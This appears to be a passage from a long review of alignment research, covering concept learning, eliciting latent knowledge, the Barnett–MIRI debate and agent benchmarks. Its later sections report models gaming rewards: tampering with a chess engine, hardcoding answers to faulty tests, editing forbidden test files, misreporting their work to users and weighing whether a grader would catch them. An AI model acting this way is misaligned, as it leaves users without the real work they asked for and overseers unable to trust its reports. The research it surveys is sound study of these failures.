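According to the paper, some of what remains after training comes from the statistics of the data and doesn't point to a common model of reality. This is a serious objection to the Platonic hypothesis, but it matters much less for the arbiter example, because the designers want a human concept, and human writing is full of it. A network that learned "fair win" from many newspaper reports would suit them.

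People's brains may resemble one another in a similar way. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that uses only brain activity to recover a representational space common to different people. If the result holds up, it helps explain how listeners can agree on what the arbiter instruction means without discussing it, but it doesn't show whether an AI shares that space.

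*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists some proposed reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. One is that the usual training method tends to find simple structures. Another is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for just one. The second reason supports Steinhardt's view. A system that only forecasts the arbiter's announcements can manage with a crude concept of winning, but fewer crude concepts will work if it must also forecast appeals, scandals and what the loser will say to her coach.

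Similar internal structures can also differ in meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that showing a match between structures isn't enough, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active for horses and for cows on a dark night, does it mean "horse", or "horse or badly lit cow"? A state that becomes active for fair wins and for well-hidden cheating raises the same question, which is very nearly Yudkowsky's complaint about the category of what humans agree with. Two networks could therefore match exactly and both have the wrong concept.

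### Accurate orbits without gravity

The clearest evidence that a system can predict well without forming the expected concept comes from astronomy. Kepler used the shapes of the planets' orbits to predict their positions. Newton later explained the orbits by a force, and his explanation also worked for problems that Kepler's method couldn't solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would make the same step. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

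The researchers then gave the network a small amount of further training to predict the gravitational force at each point. If it had been using something like Newton's concept, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each slice of the data.

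Vafa and colleagues found an even closer parallel to the arbiter example in networks trained on sequences of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as the same. They had grouped boards by what they needed to predict the next move, and had largely lost differences that would matter to a player. A system that predicts the arbiter's announcements could likewise group an honest win with one obtained by an undetected bribe.

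Training didn't correct the heuristics, because they predicted orbits well. Their fault appeared only when the task changed. Vafa and colleagues also found that models which did better on their test adapted better to new tasks that depended on the underlying state, so training on a wider range of tasks should make a system more likely to form the right concept.

Small design choices can also determine which concept a network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a network that could see many past positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers cut the history to two positions, it learned a Newtonian model, since two positions are enough to determine the next one if you know the force. The paper calls prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. These results show that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee the right concept, though they come from small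 networks in artificial worlds, and a system that has read every physics textbook would almost certainly have the concept of gravity.

### Finding a concept inside a network

Researchers usually look for a concept with a probe, a simple program that tries to read it off the network's internal activity. *From Kepler to Newton* found force this way, although the network never stated Newton's equations. In older work on the language models BERT and ELMo, *Asking without Telling* (2020) recovered categories that nobody had labelled for the probe, including one for names that belong to persons. (This is the easy sense of "person". Terri Schiavo had a name, so the category would include her without settling anything about her life support.)

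A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network may not be using it. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can read several descriptions of the same state, probing can't show which one drives the network's behaviour. Results can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. For Othello, they differ depending on whether the researcher labels discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Someone who found a "fair win" signal in an AI would still need to check that it wasn't a signal for "looks like a fair win".

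If a reliable signal did exist, designers could try a plan that *Convergence of abstractions* describes but calls far from sufficient. Once a system's model of the world contained an accurate representation of human values, designers would build a relatively simple optimiser around the model that "points" to that representation as its target. The plan is attractive because designers would only have to select a concept that already exists, instead of attempting the hopeless job of defining a fair win.

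Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows how to do the selecting. Training rewards a system according to what its sensors and raters report, so at best it produces a goal about reports. For any picture on a webcam, there is some terrible state of the world that would produce the same picture. He allows that a system might end up caring about things in the world by accident, as humans partly did. But if developers can't choose what a trained system aims at, it seems they can't reliably make it aim at reports either, so its goal remains an open question.

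### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turns part of this problem into a technical one. It describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video. The technical problem is to get the AI to report the tampering.

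The obvious method is to attach a second output to the AI, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions in easy cases where people know the truth. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the AI's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If the same camera were in the tournament hall and the AI bribed the arbiter out of shot, the direct translator would say that money changed hands, while the human simulator would say that it didn't.

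In easy cases the simulator and the translator give identical answers, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the data favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. How much this matters depends on the amount of data, as it did with the arbiter's errors. Two wrong labels in 1,000 would give the simulator only a small advantage, but 2,000 in a million could outweigh the extra bits it needs to describe how people make mistakes.

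Christiano and colleagues tried using penalties to make training produce the translator rather than the simulator, and looked for a counterexample to each penalty. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator, which needs only a dictionary, over the simulator, which needs a model of how people think. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's concepts get further from ours. If the AI models the world as atoms, a translation of "how many people are in the room?" could be longer than the model of a person. A penalty on computing time fails if imitating human reasoning takes little computation and the AI's model is enormous, although Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was more promising. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A simulator could satisfy this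 by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories a person would find believable.

These counterexamples only have to be possible, because the researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case. In practice, they suggested training many reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering. They thought it plausible that this would work in straightforward cases, but expected it to fail for large models that had learned to pursue aims of their own.

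*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that a translation between the two should exist for things that leave plenty of traces, such as a diamond or a payment, but it doesn't provide one.

Christiano and colleagues also asked for less than Yudkowsky did in 2013. They set borderline cases aside and wanted honest answers only to questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer. An AI that could give such answers might have no settled view about grippers, but it could still tell the arbiter, before she ruled, that someone had moved the rook and that the opponent's train had been cancelled deliberately. Knowing this, she could give the considered verdict herself.

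## What language models show about understanding without hand-coding

Designers can use a system's concept of a fair win to set its goal only if the system forms that concept while they can still correct the system. The seed AI argument assumed that the concept might come too late, because a machine could get good at rewriting software before it understood what people mean. Language models are the best evidence so far about which comes first, since they handle ordinary English very well without being superintelligent.

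### How a model learns what an arbiter is

A language model starts as a network of random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it predicts an enormous amount of text one piece at a time. Nobody tells it what an arbiter is. Suppose the training text includes a news report that reads "A spectator whispered a move to Black, so the arbiter expelled him." A network that has learned only that a verb should follow "arbiter" might give "expelled" a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits. A network that has also learned what arbiters do about outside help might give it 1 in 8, for a loss of 3 bits. Training pushes the network toward the lower loss, and other passages push it to learn about "appeal", "forfeit" and "cheat" in the same way.

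The text also includes cases where the announced result differs from people's considered verdict. Reports of a scandal often say that a player was declared the winner and then explain why he didn't deserve it. A network that confuses the two will be bad at predicting the rest of such a report.

After pretraining, the network only continues text. Given the arbiter example, it might add a second instruction, as if completing a list of exercises. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's ratings of its outputs. A separate program learns to predict these ratings. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, so it begins with whatever the model has learned about fairness and bribes. A rater can mark down an answer that suggests paying the arbiter without anyone having to define bribery. The correction also tends to carry over to threats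 and forged scoresheets, because the network already treats them as similar to bribery.

This helps explain why a few examples can be enough. For the classifier given only ten bare facts about each game, millions of labellings were still possible after 1,000 examples. But if a learner starts with 1,000 ready-made concepts, one of which is "fair win", ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels are enough in principle to pick it out, because ten such labels can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, concepts. Real training is much messier, and picking out the raters' concept doesn't determine what the network will aim at.

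### Barnett's argument

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make MIRI more optimistic. He was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones well enough for designers to use it. He stated repeatedly that he was not claiming MIRI had once denied that AIs would understand human values, though people often read him that way.

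An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would describe them to anyone who asked. He thought its answers to ethical questions were nearly as good as an average person's, and that it generally did what people meant. He expected that designers could ask a later model whether any given outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". Designers could then try to make an AI care about that function, though having it wouldn't by itself make the AI care. Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon make such judgements about as reliably as people.

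A language model gives the programmer a fifth way to write the arbiter goal, after the checkmate test, the button, the classifier and the dictionary definition. The programmer describes the game to the model and asks whether an informed, competent and uninfluenced arbiter would say that the AI had won.

Barnett quoted Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he retold the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at anything like the cauldron task.

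He also anticipated the reply that average human judgement isn't good enough. In the Outcome Pump story, he pointed out, the user's brain already contains everything the wish leaves out, including the knowledge that the mother should survive unburned. If the problem was to get such judgements into a usable form, a model that makes them about as well as the user does solves much of it.

### The replies from MIRI

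Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was still the AI's preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need bearings, but improving them shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful that it will work.

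Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned. One reader tried to restate the disagreement in terms of length, arguing that human values may be too complicated to write down, but "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction. The response was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another reader called this a bad analogy, because phoning a person fails mainly when that person is trying to control a superintelligence smarter than they are. Someone added in a separate comment that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow its whole train of thought.

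That answers the complaint about strangers well. It doesn't address a planner that searches through a billion plans and finds the few that the model wrongly approves. Giving the model more context would help, but nobody knows how much.

Soares at first had trouble understanding Barnett's point. He looked up the abstract of his own paper on value learning, which said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". After several attempts to restate the point, he suggested that MIRI had expected extracting human values from human data to take a lot of work, and that it had turned out to take little. Barnett accepted this version as the closest.

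Soares then objected that GPT-4 had done only the easy part, which is working out, for example, that someone should call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He wrote that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning concepts that stay good when something very powerful pursues them. He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either, though he thought careful people might do it indirectly, by telling an AI to work out what they would want after long reflection.

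Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do and the next models couldn't. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with an indirect proposal of this kind by itself. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability in question, so a model's failure wouldn't weaken Barnett's argument much.

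### What was predicted and what is true

Part of this dispute is about what MIRI and Soares used to believe. Barnett's quotations support his claim that MIRI expected a usable function for judging outcomes to be hard to get, and the abstract supports Soares's claim that he had always thought understanding was not enough. Both claims can be true, and much of the argument came from treating them as incompatible.

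MIRI's forecast of the timing was wrong. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues there acknowledged in writing that neither of them had predicted language ability like GPT-4's before AI could match humans in general science. A reader found an old exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky welcomed the line. Someone else objected that people would once have said the same about playing a good game of chess, and that objection now looks more accurate than the original claim.

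In 2023, Yudkowsky saw language models as a small reason for hope. He thought the success of deep learning in general outweighed that hope, because nobody can see what such networks are doing.

Three factual questions remain, regardless of what anyone predicted: how well language models judge outcomes, whether their judgements hold up when a powerful optimiser searches for mistakes in them, and whether designers can make a system's choices depend on those judgements. People can test the first now.

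One comment on the debate suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when someone asks them what they value or what they would do. MIRI meant what people would value after ideal reflection. To get the first, one can ask GPT-4, or a random person. The second would require new moral concepts and arguments, which the commenter thought about as hard to produce as new science and far beyond GPT-4. (He also doubted that ideal reflection has a well-defined result.)

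Barnett accepted that the full problem involved the second meaning. But MIRI had recommended building AIs for limited tasks before building any AI that would run the world, and had said a limited task might need a much less complete description of what people value. The arbiter example is a limited task. Any competent arbiter can explain what is wrong with the bribe and the cancelled train, so those are values in Barnett's sense. The word "uninfluenced" is closer to MIRI's sense.

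### Human concepts come early

Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that because models are pretrained largely on human writing, they have to learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". He grants that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motivations.

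This weakens MIRI's comparison with evolution. Carlsmith argues that natural selection couldn't have given people the goal of spreading their genes, because until quite recently people had no concept of genetic fitness for such a goal to refer to. But a language model already has a concept of playing fair when a developer trains it to do so.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count strange AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count ordinary good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Models often behave well in situations that differ from their training, and he thinks these cases should count as evidence too.

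He puts several limits on his argument. Researchers often find human-like concepts inside networks, but they tend to find what they look for. He thinks it quite plausible that anyone who really understood how current systems make decisions would find their motivations very alien. On motivation, he claims only that early concepts raise a probability. He doesn't say by how much, and it would be hard to measure.

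### Instructions with something missing

Barnett wrote that GPT-4 could reliably follow basic instructions. Since then, people have begun giving newer models whole jobs, along with tools that can delete things. Two benchmarks from 2026 test what such agents do when an instruction leaves something out, as the arbiter example does.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on 69 kinds of routine software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. For each task they kept the files, the tools and the correct action the same and varied only the wording. The prompts covered four levels of clarity about what to do, four about which object to do it to, and two levels of possible damage, making 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. A clear instruction named one object exactly, while a vague one might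 mention "the old one" when several objects fitted. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

The researchers tested five combinations of model and surrounding software, using mostly small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than it should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but those shares are 27.0% to 46.3%. Vagueness about the object caused most of these errors. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were entirely correct. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were, and the agent changed the wrong object in 75.1%.

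A person told to delete "the old one" couldn't know which one either, but would probably ask before deleting anything important. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of its runs with one set of software and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in only 1.7%. Agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more harm, acting in 65.5% of the low-damage runs and 64.0% of the high-damage ones.

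In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, wrote complete instructions for each, and then made six worse versions of those instructions, in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each run with four sets of surrounding software, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. The percentages below are averages over all 20 combinations of model and software.

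| Problem with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The zero in the last row is for rules that nobody had told the agents about, such as a ban on using certain data sources. A human contractor might have broken many of them too. When the agents knew the rules, they kept them 98.7% of the time. The result shows that these models can't be relied on to guess local rules, which chess tournaments have many of. We can't conclude from it that they would bribe an arbiter unless someone told them not to, because the training text is full of people who disapprove of bribery, unlike the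 use of an obscure data source.

The low scores for missing goals are also partly a product of the test. An agent that stopped to ask a question got no answer, so its run usually counted as unfinished. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. If *C* is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, *J* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *F* is that average, the new score for the run is

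(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*.

This raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules are missing, mainly because the agents seldom asked about rules. When an agent can't tell what to produce, it has an obvious question to ask, but it can finish the job without noticing that a rule is missing.

Whether an agent asks also depends on the software around it. Ji and colleagues found that one small OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own software and in 10.5% with another program. They suspect that OpenAI's software makes asking easier. Another test, *LHAW* (2026), gives agents a tool for questioning the user and a sentence telling them to use it for missing details, but leaves each agent to decide whether anything is missing. The AI in the assistance game faced the same choice, and asking was worth more than either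 bribing or playing on, but that AI explicitly represented its own uncertainty.

"Reliably" should also mean that a system does the same thing each time it gets the same instruction. In the *AM-Bench* runs with incomplete instructions, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases, but all three times in only 11.0%. Someone who saw one successful run could easily overestimate the model's reliability.

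### Is a gripper a hand?

Courts decide questions much like the one about the robot's grippers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a judge who may have to decide whether a park's ban on vehicles covers an ambulance. Some American judges have begun to consult language models about such questions. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

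*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of words with existing data on human judgements. The models' answers varied with model family, model size and the phrasing of the question. Some models agreed with people only for certain phrasings. Using the models' output probabilities instead of their final answers wasn't reliable either.

This is a problem for Barnett's function. If "Did the AI win?" and "Would a competent arbiter accept this result?" can get different answers about the same game, a programmer has several functions and has to choose one. The problem is worse if the AI being judged can choose the wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 descriptions of a bribed win has an independent 5% chance of getting a "yes". The chance that at least one gets a "yes" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

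*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. There may not be one for the grippers. Ten competent arbiters might split six to four on whether a gripper is a hand, and a model that answers "yes" hides the split. Barnett's standard of an average person has the same weakness, because people disagree. For instance, customs about gifts to officials vary between countries, and a model trained mostly on English text may have learned mostly one side's view of when a gift becomes a bribe.

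None of this affects the easy cases much. Those who disagree about grippers, or about what counts as landscaping, can still almost all agree that threatening the arbiter's family doesn't count as winning.

### Good with words, bad at chess

Stockfish plays superb chess but understands nothing about arbiters. Language models have often understood the rules and the role of arbiters but struggled to play a whole game. The rules of chess appear all over the internet, so a model trained on that text should easily be able to explain how a knight moves or why tournaments have arbiters.

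*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Most people who know the rules and pay attention can beat such an opponent. Many of the leading models struggled to finish their games or to win consistently, though models trained to reason at length before answering did clearly better. The recorded failures included illegal moves and invented actions as well as losses, so some of them came from not following the format of the game and are weak evidence about the models' grasp of chess strategy.

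In *ChessArena* (2025), models chose worse moves when they weren't given a list of the legal ones. Even a model specially trained in chess scored lower on all three measures of move choice without the list. Knowing the rules well enough to explain them evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can apply them to 32 pieces at once.

Small error rates also add up over a game. If each move independently has a 99% chance of being legal, a player has only a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. Under the Laws of Chess, a second illegal move normally loses the game. Both benchmarks are from 2025, and newer models may play much better, but language models could discuss fair play well before they could reliably beat a random opponent.

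This counts against the first position's claim that understanding is a by-product of the power to win. It also counts, less directly, against the order of events in the seed AI story, where the skill that mattered was programming. Models have become very good at programming, but they learned from human text first and could already read the instruction by the time they could do serious work on software.

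### From present systems to a superintelligence

Language models settle part of the question of timing by showing that a system can learn a workable concept of a fair win, without being given a definition, while people can still test and retrain it. If developers instead build a superintelligence that learns little from human writing, the seed AI argument could still apply to it.

The benchmark failures are poor evidence that a superintelligence would misunderstand the arbiter example, because a much more capable system would probably no longer guess which branch to delete or give different answers to reworded questions. The failures matter more for the plan of using today's models to define the goal, because designers would be copying the models' concept before it had improved.

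Soares worried that this kind of copying would fail if designers told a superintelligence to pursue whatever a language model's representation of a human would endorse after long reflection, because subtle flaws in the representation would compound into large differences in the result. Carlsmith thinks that developers can tolerate more error if they set a less demanding goal. A program that sorts pictures of cats can be useful without matching human judgement on every picture, and an AI can follow instructions and refuse to seize power without sharing all of its makers' values. But he too calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motivations to turn down chances to take power.

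Another participant in the Barnett debate questioned whether better understanding makes the right goal any more likely. A model that understands the world well can specify any concept in it with a short description, including the wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose pretraining shortens the description of "fair win" from 40 bits to 12, and that of "what the arbiter announces" from 37 bits to 9. If training favours shorter descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the announced result is 2³, or 8, times as likely to become the goal as the fair win, both before and after pretraining.

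Designers can change those odds with evidence. A single rejected bribe counts heavily against the reading that the goal is the announced result, as it did for the value learner, and a model that already has the concept of a bribe can learn from the rejection immediately. But a model that understands arbiters well enough to learn from such a test may also recognize that it is being tested.

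## Does a system that understands the goal act on it?

A system that can describe a fair win may still try to win unfairly. People now give language models a task, tools and a score, so researchers can observe what the models do when they can score well without achieving the task's purpose. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for behaviour that meets the letter of a task or its scoring but defeats its evident purpose, such as bribing the arbiter to win the chess game.

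### Tampering with a chess game

Palisade Research ran the experiment closest to the arbiter example. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some models tampered with the chess environment rather than lose, as Ozer and Nti (2026) note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*.

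Perhaps these models knew that the researchers wanted a game of chess, and tampered because it was the surest way to be recorded as the winner. Or perhaps the instruction to win was ambiguous. It doesn't forbid anything by itself, and users sometimes want an unconventional solution to a computing task. A model that took the instruction to permit tampering would have misjudged what was allowed, but it wouldn't have knowingly gone against anyone's wishes.

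Both explanations predict tampering, so observing it doesn't show which one is right. The experiment also covers only one toy setting, as Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Researchers can learn more by asking models about what they did, reading their reasoning, and changing how clearly the instruction rules out the shortcut.

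### What models say when someone asks

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a very fast program that gave correct answers (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already worked out. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

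So each explanation is right about some tasks. The ten answers are weaker evidence than they appear because they all concern one plan, and the question may suggest to the model that something is wrong. The model's reasoning before it acts is stronger evidence. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about exploits, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. In the flagged cases that METR reviewed, the private reasoning closely matched what o3 said openly about its exploit. These exploits were deliberate, but o3 could still have been mistaken about what was allowed.

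METR therefore also changed the instruction. It added one of four sentences to the prompt for a single task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. A person who had misunderstood "win" would presumably stop after hearing "don't cheat", so this is good evidence against the ambiguity explanation, though only for one model on one task.

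METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and they earn more for higher scores. It knows of only one case in which a person exploited a task the way the models do. (People have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them have used these.)

### A test that contradicts the specification

Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks in which the announced result and the result under the rules can't both be favourable. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They instructed the agent to follow the specification, told it that the task was accepted when all tests passed, and forbade it to change the test file.

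The specification is like the Laws of Chess, and the tests are like an arbiter who has one rule wrong. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty test. Each model made 120 attempts, with varying amounts of pressure in the prompt. Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself, read the cheating agents' reasoning and reports without seeing which model had produced them. The last two columns count cases where both agreed.

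| Model | Cheated | Recognised the conflict | Explained it clearly to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 |

In 454 of the 467 attempts in which they cheated (97%), the agents recognised that the specification and the tests conflicted. But they may not have known which one the user cared about more. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them," which is a bad argument but perhaps a sincere one. The agents called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in only 34% of these attempts.

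The agents' reports are more incriminating. In 159 of the 467 attempts, the agent recognised the conflict but said nothing about it or described its program as following the specification. An agent that believed it had chosen a permitted reading would have little reason to misdescribe what it had done. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol considered a special case for the faulty test, and its summarised reasoning continued, "I wonder if the grader would catch it". Kimi K3 cheated about as often as Qwen, but it usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected.

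Ozer and Nti then added a short passage to the prompt, telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that it should leave the test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 40 attempts each. This strongly suggests that the original wording had left unclear whether the specification or the test took priority. The two Claude models had followed the specification without being told to, and the other five usually hadn't.

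The passage settled the question of priority, but it also said that reporting a conflict was "an acceptable outcome", which gave an agent that cared only about acceptance an honest way to get it. The clean record therefore fits either a model that had misunderstood the user or one that wanted approval and took the easiest route to it. Also, with only 40 attempts per model, a model that cheated 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no cheating.

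### Instructions that leave less room for doubt

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) includes some tasks that an agent cannot pass under any good-faith reading of the instructions. The tests in these tasks contradict each other, so one might require a function to return 4 for a certain input while another requires 5 for the same input. An agent can pass only by altering the tests, which the instructions forbid, or by writing a program designed to exploit them.

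The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. A second prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the small, single-file tasks with either prompt. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. That reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. However, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of larger tasks taken from real software projects, even with a similarly strict prompt that made it hard to misunderstand what the user wanted.

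Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found in *BAITBENCH* that instructions had a smaller effect. They gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on new data. Adding a rule that warned against such shortcuts lowered the average rate of reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut slightly more often with the rule.

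BAITBENCH is weaker evidence that the agents knew they were doing something wrong. Its definition of reward hacking includes ordinary attempts to improve the score that happened to produce a solution useless on new data. Its basic instructions also told the agents that their goal was to get the best score. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in a large majority of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, but an agent can be aware of a shortcut without disapproving of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its hacking runs but still submitted the result.

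Ambiguity makes gaming more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports far more gaming on ambiguous programming problems than on unambiguous ones, although the benchmark has only nine ambiguous problems and 145 unambiguous ones. But all three commercial coding agents it tested also gamed some of the unambiguous problems.

The effect of a clearer instruction varies enormously with what it says:

| Change | Tested on | Gaming before | Gaming after |
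|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the specification comes first and reporting a conflict is acceptable | The five models that cheated, Ozer and Nti | 88% | 0% |
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | GPT-5 on small tasks, Zhong and colleagues | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt in place of a looser one | GPT-5 on large tasks, Zhong and colleagues | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5 on large tasks, Zhong and colleagues | 54% | 9% |
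| Option to hand the task to a person | o3 on large tasks, Zhong and colleagues | 49% | 12% |
| Notice that an auditor reviews every change | Kimi K3, Ozer and Nti | 95% | 43% |
| Notice that an auditor reviews every change | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ozer and Nti | 97% | 75% |
| General warning against invalid shortcuts | Seven agents, Prasad and colleagues | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Telling the agent exactly what to do when it can't succeed honestly reduces cheating the most, and general appeals to honesty reduce it the least. For the arbiter example, this would mean adding, "If you can't win fairly, lose, and tell us." Giving Claude Opus 4.1 a fallback, the option to call for a person, had much less effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also warn that their own prompts could name the exact exploit to avoid, while people who deploy a model, like the owner of the Outcome Pump, seldom know all the exploits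 in advance.

The auditor notice made DeepSeek and Qwen think about detection much more often, but neither cheated noticeably less. One Qwen agent edited the forbidden test file and reasoned that a human auditor would understand.

### How training can separate the goal from the concept

Suppose developers reward an AI whenever the arbiter announces that it has won. Training makes whatever the AI did before each reward more likely. That includes good play, but it also includes cheating if the AI sometimes wins after it illegally moves a rook and the arbiter doesn't notice. The AI may know that the arbiter would disapprove, but its knowledge doesn't affect the reward.

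This kind of training wouldn't erase the AI's concept of a fair win, and the AI can use that concept to get the arbiter to announce that it won.

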